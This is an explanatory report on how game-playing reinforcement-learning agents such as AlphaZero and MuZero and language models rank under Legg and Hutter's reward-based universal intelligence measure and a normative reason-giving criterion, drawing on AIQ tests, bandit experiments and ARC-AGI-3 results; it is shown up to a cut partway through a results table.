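# How reinforcement-learning agents and language models rank under reward-based and normative criteria of intelligence

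## The systems and the two tests of intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, and the same systems can rank very differently under two of the proposed definitions. Under the reward-based criterion, a system is intelligent to the degree that it gains reward across a wide range of environments, such as games. Under the normative criterion, a system is intelligent to the degree that it can take part in giving and asking for reasons, which means making claims, defending them against objections and giving them up when an objection holds. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess and Go better than any human but don't produce language. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce many reasons in text, but philosophers dispute whether this counts as giving reasons in the sense the normative criterion requires.

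### One game of chess

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. In a game of chess, a program that plays White is the agent. Its environment includes the board, the rules and the opponent, because Black's replies are part of what happens after White moves. The agent receives an observation (the current position), chooses an action (a legal move) and receives a new observation (the position after Black has answered). Each observation comes with a reward, which is a number. In chess, the reward is 0 until the game ends, and then it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. A policy can be very bad, such as always playing the legal move that comes first in the alphabet.

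Chess is hard to learn because the reward comes so late. If White loses on move 40 because of a careless pawn push on move 12, the −1 arrives 28 moves after the mistake and doesn't show which move caused the loss. Game programs therefore estimate how good a position is long before the game ends. They usually do this with a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function, which scores each position the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts, and strong players and programmers built its evaluation function by hand.

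### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero keeps the search but replaces the handmade evaluation with a neural network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave the program only the rules of each game, with no human games or opening theory (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018). The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every move, written p, and a number, v, that predicts the final result. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has not yet tried often. The number of times the search tried each move then gives a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.

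Training is a loop around this search. The network starts with random weights, so the earliest games are nonsense, and the program plays both sides. When a game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference shrinks as the network's prediction gets closer to the real result. The logarithm term moves the network's first guess towards the search's better one, and the last term keeps the weights from growing large. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from, and this cycle continues for 700,000 training steps. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

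In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo, and in Go it won 61% against its own predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues used the same network design and training settings for all three games, apart from the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule. But they trained a separate network for each game, so the AlphaZero that beat Stockfish shares no weights with the one that beat Elmo.

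AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out what position follows a move, which moves are legal, and whether a game is over. Its DeepMind successor, MuZero, replaces the rules with a model it learns from play, as described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020). One part of the network turns the agent's observations into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the next hidden state and a reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. Training only requires the predicted policy, value and reward to be accurate over the next few steps, so a hidden state need not resemble a chessboard. The search runs on these predictions, along with a list of legal moves for the position actually on the board. MuZero gets no such list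 for the later positions it considers in the search.

Because MuZero does not need to be given the rules, it can be used in environments that have no perfect simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari video games as well as the three board games. In Atari, MuZero observes the last 32 screen frames and the last 32 actions, chooses among 18 possible actions, and receives points during play instead of at the end. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Atari it beat the best earlier agent in 42 of the 57 games, with a median score of about 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score. Each game again had its own network, so the published results cover 60 environments and at least 60 networks. The paper's methods section mentions that one model could in principle play several games, or a game it had never encountered, but leaves both to future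 work.

### Language models

A language model begins as a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network and adjusts its weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

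Post-training turns this into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on examples of instructions followed by good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the version that relies on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the more helpful or accurate one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict what people will prefer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a constraint keeps the model's language from degrading. In the terms of the chess game, the prompt is the observation, the answer is made of actions, and the language model supplies the policy.

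Another version replaces the learned judge with a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed and repaired training runs, describes rewards that come from checks such as a unit test for code or an exact match on the answer to a sum. This is closer to the chess case, because whether the test passes doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

The training stages are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released every checkpoint and all the training data (*Olmo 3*, 2025). According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), its conversational and reasoning models share pretraining, two further rounds of text prediction and a round of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The conversational model then got more instruction tuning, followed by direct preference optimization (a method that learns from human comparisons without a reward model) and then reinforcement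 learning with checkable rewards. The reasoning model skipped the extra instruction tuning. Other models follow different sequences. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tracks models from stage to stage, includes Apertus, where reinforcement learning came before preference optimization, and an experimental line of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement-learning agents and language models both learn from reward, so this doesn't distinguish them. Language models usually do so late in training, after human text has already shaped the network. AlphaZero and MuZero trained without human text or human games.

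### Frozen systems and learning algorithms

The name "AlphaZero" can refer to the learning algorithm, which trains a network from scratch in a new environment, or to the frozen system, a trained network whose weights stay fixed during testing. Much of the disagreement about how intelligent these machines are arises because some people mean the algorithm and others mean the frozen system.

Whether AlphaZero can play Go depends on whether the name refers to the trained chess network or the learning algorithm. The frozen chess network can't play Go because its input fits an 8 × 8 board, while a Go position has 19 × 19 points, and none of its outputs represents a Go move. The learning algorithm, given the rules of Go, thousands of chips and 13 days, produces a player stronger than any human.

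AlphaZero with frozen weights still searches before every move, and it plays better with more time. Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per Go move, roughly a hundred times as long as in training. Its play kept improving with more search time, even though its weights did not change.

Separate training runs of the same algorithm can produce players of very different strength. The supplement to the MuZero paper reports ten runs on each of five Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man the runs ended close together, with a mean score of 210,060 and a standard deviation of 15,521. In Q\*bert they varied widely, with a mean of 237,394 and a standard deviation of 193,266, and a single score for MuZero would hide that spread. AlphaZero was more consistent, and Silver and colleagues found similar performance in all their independent runs.

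The language models that people use and test are nearly always frozen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company takes snapshots during training and, unless it states otherwise, evaluates the final ones. The two models share identical weights and differ in their safeguards. Those weights were tested in software engineering, mathematics, computer use, healthcare, protein design and legal work, among other areas. A frozen language model can still get better at a task during a conversation, because the user's examples and corrections become part of its input. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. It makes the distinction between a frozen system and one that is still learning less clear than it is for a chess network, which takes in positions and cannot receive advice.

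Generality, in the plain sense, is the range of different tasks a system can do, or learn to do, without anyone rebuilding it for each one. "Can do" suits a frozen system and "learn to do" suits a learning algorithm, and the builders of these systems emphasize different parts of the definition. Silver and colleagues use "general" in their title to describe the algorithm, while Anthropic's evaluations measure the breadth of a single set of weights. Comparing the AlphaZero algorithm with a frozen Claude therefore means comparing a method for training systems with one trained system.

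Generality is also separate from strength. AlphaZero's chess network beats Stockfish but is no more general, since both play only chess. Counting tasks takes some judgement. The 57 Atari games share a screen format, a set of actions and a points-based score, so one person might count them as 57 tasks and another as a single family.

### The two criteria

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known statement of the reward-based criterion. Legg and Hutter gathered informal definitions of intelligence from experts, picked out what these had in common and turned it into a formula that sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. They wanted a measure that would apply to a human, a dog, a robot or a chatbot, so it could not depend on particular senses, goals or hardware. Their reason for using reward came from animal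 research. An examiner cannot explain a task to a rat, or assume that an arbitrary machine understands instructions, but can reward either one for the right behaviour. Legg and Hutter concede that the score mixes up how well a subject solves the task with how quickly it finds out what the task is.

The normative criterion comes from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who developed it as an account of human thought and language. Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale have applied it to artificial minds. "Normative" here means that it concerns what speakers owe one another and what they have a right to say. If a chess player puts a knight on f5 and announces that it wins the queen, she owes an answer to anyone who asks how. She is also committed to whatever follows from her claim, for instance that Black can't simply take the knight, and she ought to withdraw it if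 someone points out that Black can. A player incapable of any of this could make the same move, and it would be just as strong. In a 2018 conversation with Mackay, the editor of his book *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani puts problem-solving and other task-directed behaviour on the lowest level of a hierarchy, with mind above it and intelligence proper at the top. He argues that adding more learning algorithms cannot by itself produce standards for judging and revising one's own thoughts. Mackay stresses that intelligence in this sense implies a community with a shared language.

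### Published and inferred rankings

Several partial rankings exist. Silver and colleagues and Schrittwieser and colleagues ranked their programs against others by match results and points, which measure strength at particular games. Legg and Hutter used their measure to order some simple learning algorithms, ten years before AlphaZero existed. Negarestani ranks a whole class of behaviour below intelligence proper. Placing AlphaZero on Legg and Hutter's scale of universal intelligence, or in the class Negarestani ranks lowest, requires applying one author's criterion to another's measurements. This report labels such placements "inferred" from here on. The full comparison of both kinds of system under both criteria is also inferred. A published study may already make that comparison, but this report does not rely on one.

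## Intelligence as reward across many environments, and where it places game-playing agents

Legg and Hutter argue for the reward-based criterion partly by comparing it with the alternatives. In the Turing test, judges exchange typed messages with a hidden partner and decide whether it is a person or a machine. The result is only a pass or a fail, so it can't show that one program is slightly better than another. It also depends on the judges, and at least one human has failed because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. IQ tests give a number, but they rely on the assumption that the subject isn't a collection of routines written for IQ questions, which is safe to assume about people but not about software.

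Measuring intelligence by total reward avoids these problems. No judge has to decide how human a subject seems, and the total is a number, so small improvements show up.

The definition also doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in a table, which hardly seems intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't mind how an agent succeeds, provided it succeeds across a huge range of problems. They argue similarly that if understanding improves performance somewhere, the score already includes it, and if it never does, it has no practical importance. Defenders of the normative criterion reject this last claim.

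The amount of computing an agent uses doesn't affect its score either. A rat that learned as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller, so AlphaZero's 5,000 chips don't lower its score. Slow learning does lower the score. The "reward is enough" thesis holds that the pursuit of reward could also explain where abilities like language come from, but that is a separate question from whether reward is a good measure.

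### The formula

Legg and Hutter call their score universal intelligence and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π, can follow any policy and could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment is μ, and the sum runs over every environment in a very large set.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess, so its V will be higher than that of an agent that always guesses one.

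Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, which keeps it finite and leaves the timing of rewards to each environment. The more common method is discounting, where a reward counts for less the later it arrives. But an agent that discounts by 5% per step has no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed rate, some tasks require planning further ahead. In several of Legg and Hutter's examples, the available reward halves every round, so an agent that needs ten rounds to learn what to do misses nearly all the reward.

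The set contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. These environments can include chance events as long as a program can calculate their probabilities. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and the rest of the formula weights them unequally.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print them. The length also depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter fix a "reference machine", which is in effect a choice of language.

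The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. An agent in an unknown environment has the same problem, since many possible environments fit what it has seen. Because of the weights, it scores higher on average if it assumes it is in one of the simple ones.

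Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why the words "on average" matter. A man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. Any intelligent player says yes by the thirteenth note, but the man then shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. The first player still gets the higher score, as Legg and Hutter intend, because environments with a special trap in round thirteen take more bits to describe than environments without one, and so carry less weight in the average.

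Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. A very intricate environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It would have a small weight in the sum even though it is as easy as possible.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute the exact universal intelligence of a real agent. Rankings have to come from general arguments or from approximations.

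### Deep Blue below a simple table

Legg and Hutter argued for a ranking of several agents. One, a very basic learner, keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. When it meets an observation again, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. This learner ranks above an agent that acts completely at random, because almost every environment has some regularity that the learner will pick up using its table.

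The table learner also ranks above Deep Blue. Deep Blue's expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can't exploit even a trivial pattern anywhere else. Legg and Hutter think a measure of general intelligence should rank Deep Blue this low. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. They rank the random agent lowest of all agents that aren't actively trying to do badly, so Deep Blue falls between the random agent and the table learner.

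Better learners rank higher than the basic table. In one environment, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic table can't learn this because it has no record of the previous action. A table that covers the last two steps can learn it. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times as large (before the halving each round). An agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom except for occasional random climbs, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

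AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier, has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. It considers every environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Legg and Hutter don't say where humans would rank. People would surely do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind people or might even be ahead.

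All of this is inferred from the form of the formula, without running the agents. The argument is convincing for Deep Blue because the gap is so large.

### Where AlphaZero and MuZero would rank (inferred)

The placements here are inferred by applying Legg and Hutter's reasoning to systems built after they wrote.

A frozen AlphaZero chess network ranks close to Deep Blue. It plays far better chess, but this improves only one term of the sum, which has a tiny weight and was already close to its maximum for Deep Blue. To use the network outside chess, someone would have to translate each observation into an 8 × 8 board and each chess move into an available action. The resulting behaviour would have no useful connection to the reward, so the table learner ranks above the network.

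AlphaZero's learning algorithm has no clear position in this ranking. In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent receives only observations and rewards, but AlphaZero's search needs the rules. The algorithm also plays both sides during training, which isn't possible if the opponent is a fixed part of the environment. AlphaZero would probably do very well if it were given the rules of each environment, but this would test planning with known rules, so its scores wouldn't be comparable with those of agents that had to discover the rules themselves.

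MuZero's algorithm fits much better. Legg and Hutter count any rule that maps histories to actions as an agent, so if MuZero starts with random weights in each environment and trains as it goes, the whole procedure, including the weight updates, is a single agent. It learns its own model from observations, actions and rewards, and it can plan many steps ahead. The published version needs a list of legal moves for the current position and a fixed set of actions, so it would need small adjustments to fit fully.

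MuZero's algorithm should rank above any frozen game network. Whether it also ranks above the table learner depends on how quickly it learns simple environments, which the published results for Atari and board games don't show. In the Two Coins Game, a table needs a few dozen tosses, while a large network with random weights may need many more, and the agent never recovers the reward it misses in the meantime. MuZero's advantage is in complicated environments, each of which has little weight in the measure.

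### A worked example

Suppose only four environments exist, and their shortest descriptions take 3, 5, 8 and 2,000 bits (all numbers in this example are invented). The last environment is chess. The frozen chess network earns half the available reward by luck in the three simple environments and all of it in chess. The learner does well in the simple environments and plays decent but beatable chess.

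| Environment | Weight | Network's reward | Network's points | Learner's reward | Learner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.1125 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.9 | 0.0281 |
| 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.5 | 0.0020 | 0.8 | 0.0031 |
| Chess, 2,000 bits | about 10⁻⁶⁰² | 1 | about 10⁻⁶⁰² | 0.6 | about 10⁻⁶⁰² |
| Total | | | about 0.080 | | about 0.144 |

The learner scores much higher than the network. Perfect chess changes the network's score only in the 603rd decimal place, and the learner would still rank higher if it lost every game.

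*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. This is probably an overstatement. A single complex environment has almost no weight, but the number of possible environments grows very quickly with complexity, so the complex ones can still matter together. The example doesn't show this because it includes only one of them. Still, excellence at any one complicated game, which is what AlphaZero is famous for, adds almost nothing to an agent's score.

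### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated environments by writing random programs, let the agent interact with each one for a fixed number of steps, and averaged the rewards. The average needs no separate weights because random sampling already produces short programs more often. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance that a random string of bits will match it.

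The AIQ test uses BF as its reference machine, a minimal programming language with eight symbols in which nearly any string is a valid program. An added instruction writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. Each program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. The test discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in one turn. The first bit of each program determines whether the signs of its rewards are reversed, which gives an agent that acts at random an AIQ of zero.

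Most of the agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 steps, they finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier steps.
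5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate as well.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter episodes because its complex model of the environment takes longer to learn, and the same could easily happen to MuZero. The sampled environments were also less trivial than the worked example might suggest. Just over 60% of the programs had more than ten symbols, and Legg and Veness often couldn't work out what an environment was doing once its program reached about 30 symbols.

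The reversed rewards guarantee that a frozen game player scores the same as the random agent, however well it plays, which the original formula doesn't. Every environment has an equally likely twin that rewards the opposite results, such as a version of chess in which White gets +1 for being checkmated. A person who kept receiving −1 for winning would soon start losing on purpose. A frozen AlphaZero network takes in positions but not rewards, so it would keep winning. Its results in the two versions would cancel out, making its inferred AIQ exactly zero.

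*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the original experiments. The new results matched the originals well for Freq and the three forms of Q-learning, but not for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of available actions also somewhat affected the results, contrary to the original report. Vadinský considers the test reliable overall but warns that the differences between agents are small and that the environments may not be complex enough.

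Later experiments added agents with neural networks. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compares ordinary Q-learning with two agents that adjust a policy directly, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). With enough training, all of them reached a similar maximum AIQ. With little training, the differences were large. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO then improved faster than VPG. Neural networks did better in Dvořák's thesis, *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*. When Dvořák compared the best configuration of every agent, two deep Q-learning agents, which replace Q-learning's table with a network, ranked highest, with no significant difference between them.

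None of these experiments included AlphaZero or MuZero, but the results make it risky to assume that MuZero's algorithm would score far above an agent that uses a table. Neural networks are most useful when there are too many situations to list, as on an Atari screen, and a five-symbol BF environment has few. Another Czech thesis, *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ*, identifies a related weakness in AIQ, which weights environments by how probable their programs are without accounting for how hard they are to solve.

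### Humans and Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a program the same test in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). Each of its seven environments is a small network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around the network in a repeating pattern, Good leaving positive rewards behind and Evil leaving negative ones. The subject can see both characters but has to find out which is which, and then tries to land on the cells with positive rewards. An environment lasts between 20 and 80 moves. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and random movement has an expected score of 0. The characters were shown as neutral symbols because a skull and crossbones, for example, would have hinted to the humans which one was Evil.

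Twenty people from a university department and a Q-learning agent were tested. The humans averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, and the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.444) than for the humans (−0.257).

The tie may not mean that Q-learning and humans are equally capable. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had first tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best one, and the characters in the environments never reacted to the subject's actions. The humans also had an advantage, because they could carry what they learned from one environment to the next, while Q-learning started afresh each time.

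Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't believe that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, so they conclude that the test isn't general enough. They mainly suspect the weighting, because if most environments are very simple, there is little room for rich interaction or for building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness instead suspect that small networks with random connections happen to suit algorithms. In the follow-up *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) consider adding other agents to the environments, because cooperation and competition were almost absent from the first test.

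The conclusion may well be right, but it is awkward for a reward-based criterion whose appeal was that it didn't start from human intelligence. A test built on this criterion failed to rank humans highest, and the researchers took that as evidence against the test. Legg and Hutter had allowed for the other possibility, that humans don't have an especially high universal intelligence.

### The reference machine

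The most serious objection to universal intelligence is that it depends on the choice of programming language, or reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because a program for the old machine can run on the new one through a translator. This constant is harmless for most purposes, but the formula uses complexity in an exponent, so a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

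In the worked example, suppose a different machine has chess nearly built in, so that chess takes 2 bits instead of 2,000 and the other environments stay the same. Chess then has a weight of 0.25. The frozen network's score rises to about 0.330 and the learner's to about 0.294, so the network now scores higher. If chess takes 3 bits, the learner still scores slightly higher.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem has no limit. They use a slightly wider set of environments and scale all scores between 0 and 1. In their proof, they start with any legitimate set of weights, move nearly all the weight onto one chosen environment, and spread the small remainder ε over the rest in the same proportions as before. The new weights are still legitimate and correspond to some reference machine.

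The next step is to build an environment around AIXI's first action. An agent that starts with that action gets a reward of 0 forever, and an agent that starts with any other action gets a reward of 1 forever. With almost all the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most ε, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε, however poor its other choices are. For ε = 0.01, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.99. The same construction would reverse the order of any two agents with different first actions, including a frozen chess network and a table learner (inferred).

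A second construction by Leike and Hutter can make any computable policy score close to the maximum for intelligence. It puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but permanently reduces its reward to 0 once it deviates. On a suitable machine, "do nothing" is then almost the most intelligent policy possible. An AIXI built with these weights would also follow the chosen policy, unless it already expected very little reward from doing so. It would never learn that the real world doesn't punish deviation, because it would never deviate. A system that only predicts a sequence can discover its errors without trying other actions, since it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

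The usual reply is that these machines are absurd and that a natural one would rank agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that the ranking can change with the machine. They proposed allowing only simple machines and expected the choice among them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness offer some evidence for this view. The first machine they tried, BF, ranked agents sensibly, and minor changes to it did not affect the results much. But they acknowledge that BF is only one machine, and Vadinský found that the results were more sensitive to the settings.

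"Natural" is also hard to define. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to find machines that other machines can simulate easily, which failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. This would exclude a machine with a complete chess program built in, but it would be less effective against one that favours "do nothing", since that policy takes very few bits to write down. Leike and Hutter also note that somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

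A more promising requirement is symmetry between reward and punishment, which *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests may be a desirable property of a reference machine. On a symmetric machine, if an agent scores x, then an agent that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards scores −x. This swap doesn't change an agent that ignores rewards, so such an agent must score 0. Neither a do-nothing agent nor a frozen chess network can then rank first. AIQ's reversed rewards have the same effect. Symmetry still leaves many machines to choose from, and they may rank two learning agents differently. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) says the choice of machine is still widely seen as a main challenge for the theory of prediction on which AIXI rests.

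One could also accept the dependence. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that it could be a feature, because there are many kinds of intelligence, and a machine on which chess-like environments are easy to program would measure chess intelligence. This is reasonable, but it gives up the single scale that made the criterion attractive, since one would always have to specify which machine a score was for.

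Most of this doesn't change the low rank of frozen game networks. Reversing it would require a machine with the right game practically built in, and even that isn't enough if the machine is symmetric. The order of MuZero's algorithm and the simpler learners is much less certain, because the measured gaps between learners are small and depend on settings and training time.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead supports the wide range of environments in Legg and Hutter's definition but rejects their use of Occam's razor to favor simple ones. This would remove the reason for giving chess almost no weight. But an infinite set of environments still needs unequal weights, so anyone who drops simplicity needs another basis for setting them.

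## How language models score when only reward counts

A language model can take part in almost any environment because it accepts any observation that can be written as text or shown as an image, whereas a chess network accepts only chess positions and can hardly earn reward anywhere else. But the amount of reward a language model earns varies a lot, and depends partly on what the model is allowed to remember.

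### A language model as a policy

A language model needs a program called a harness to act in an environment. The harness puts the current observation and any reward into the model's input. The model writes its reasoning and names an action. The harness then carries out the action, adds the new observation to the input, and runs the model again.

The model's weights stay frozen, so only its input, or context, changes between move 1 and move 50. The context serves as the model's memory. The model can base each action on the full history if the context contains all of it, but has less information if the harness deletes old moves. Contexts also have a maximum length, so in a long game the harness has to cut old material or compact it, which means replacing it with a summary.

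In-context reinforcement learning happens when the rewards recorded in a model's context lead it to earn more. Some researchers have trained networks specifically to do this, using records of other reinforcement-learning agents. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can large language models explore in-context?* whether ordinary language models can do it without that training.

### Bandits and other simple environments

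Krishnamurthy and colleagues used multi-armed bandits, which are like a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. In each round, the agent picks a machine and sees only that machine's payout. The rules take few bits to describe, so bandits have a large weight in the universal intelligence formula.

The difficulty is deciding when to stop exploring. Suppose machine A pays $1 in 60% of rounds and machine B pays $1 in 40%. An agent tries each machine once and from then on always plays the one with the better average. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A pays nothing on its first try and B pays. A's average is then 0 and B's can never fall back to 0, so the agent plays B forever and earns about 20 cents a round less than it would on A. The basic table learner from the previous section avoids this because it acts at random 10% of the time, so it keeps trying A and eventually finds out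 that A is better.

The language models of 2024 often fell into this kind of trap. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with a description of the bandit and the history of choices and payouts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of each machine's results instead of the raw history.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied three ways models fail at bandits and tic-tac-toe. Greediness is settling too early on whatever has worked best so far. Frequency bias is repeating the action that appears most often in the context, even if it earns little reward. The third is a gap between knowing and doing, where the model has the knowledge to act well but doesn't use it. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning made it explore more and narrowed this gap. This shows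 that training can reduce these failures, but not that a model with frozen weights can overcome them by itself.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested exploitation and exploration separately. It found that language models were worse than a simple linear regression at using the data they already had, but useful for suggesting what to try when there were many options with meaningful descriptions. Their usefulness for exploration would help little in most environments in Legg and Hutter's sum, because an action there is usually just a symbol (inferred).

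Results on number sequences are similarly mixed. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) asked older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write formulas or programs that reproduce sequences of increasing complexity. As the sequences became more complex, the answers became longer and less structured, and some simply contained the sequence itself, which doesn't require finding a pattern. But the test involves only prediction, with no actions or rewards, and the reward-based formula gives simple sequences the most weight anyway.

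These experiments show that a system can write a good essay about slot machines and still play them badly. But they all used models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3

The newest models have been tested on a set of unfamiliar games called *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game is a series of levels on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the official prompt tells the model little more than that it is playing a game and should win. This is close to what Legg and Hutter intended when they chose reward over instructions, although the only reward here is finishing a level.

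The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. To set the baseline, ten members of the public play each game for the first time. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who complete it. The Foundation only considers a game if at least two of the ten finish it.

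In March 2026 the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize listed scores of 97% or more for models from three companies. The scores in this table's first column come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Model | Listed score | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
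| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% |

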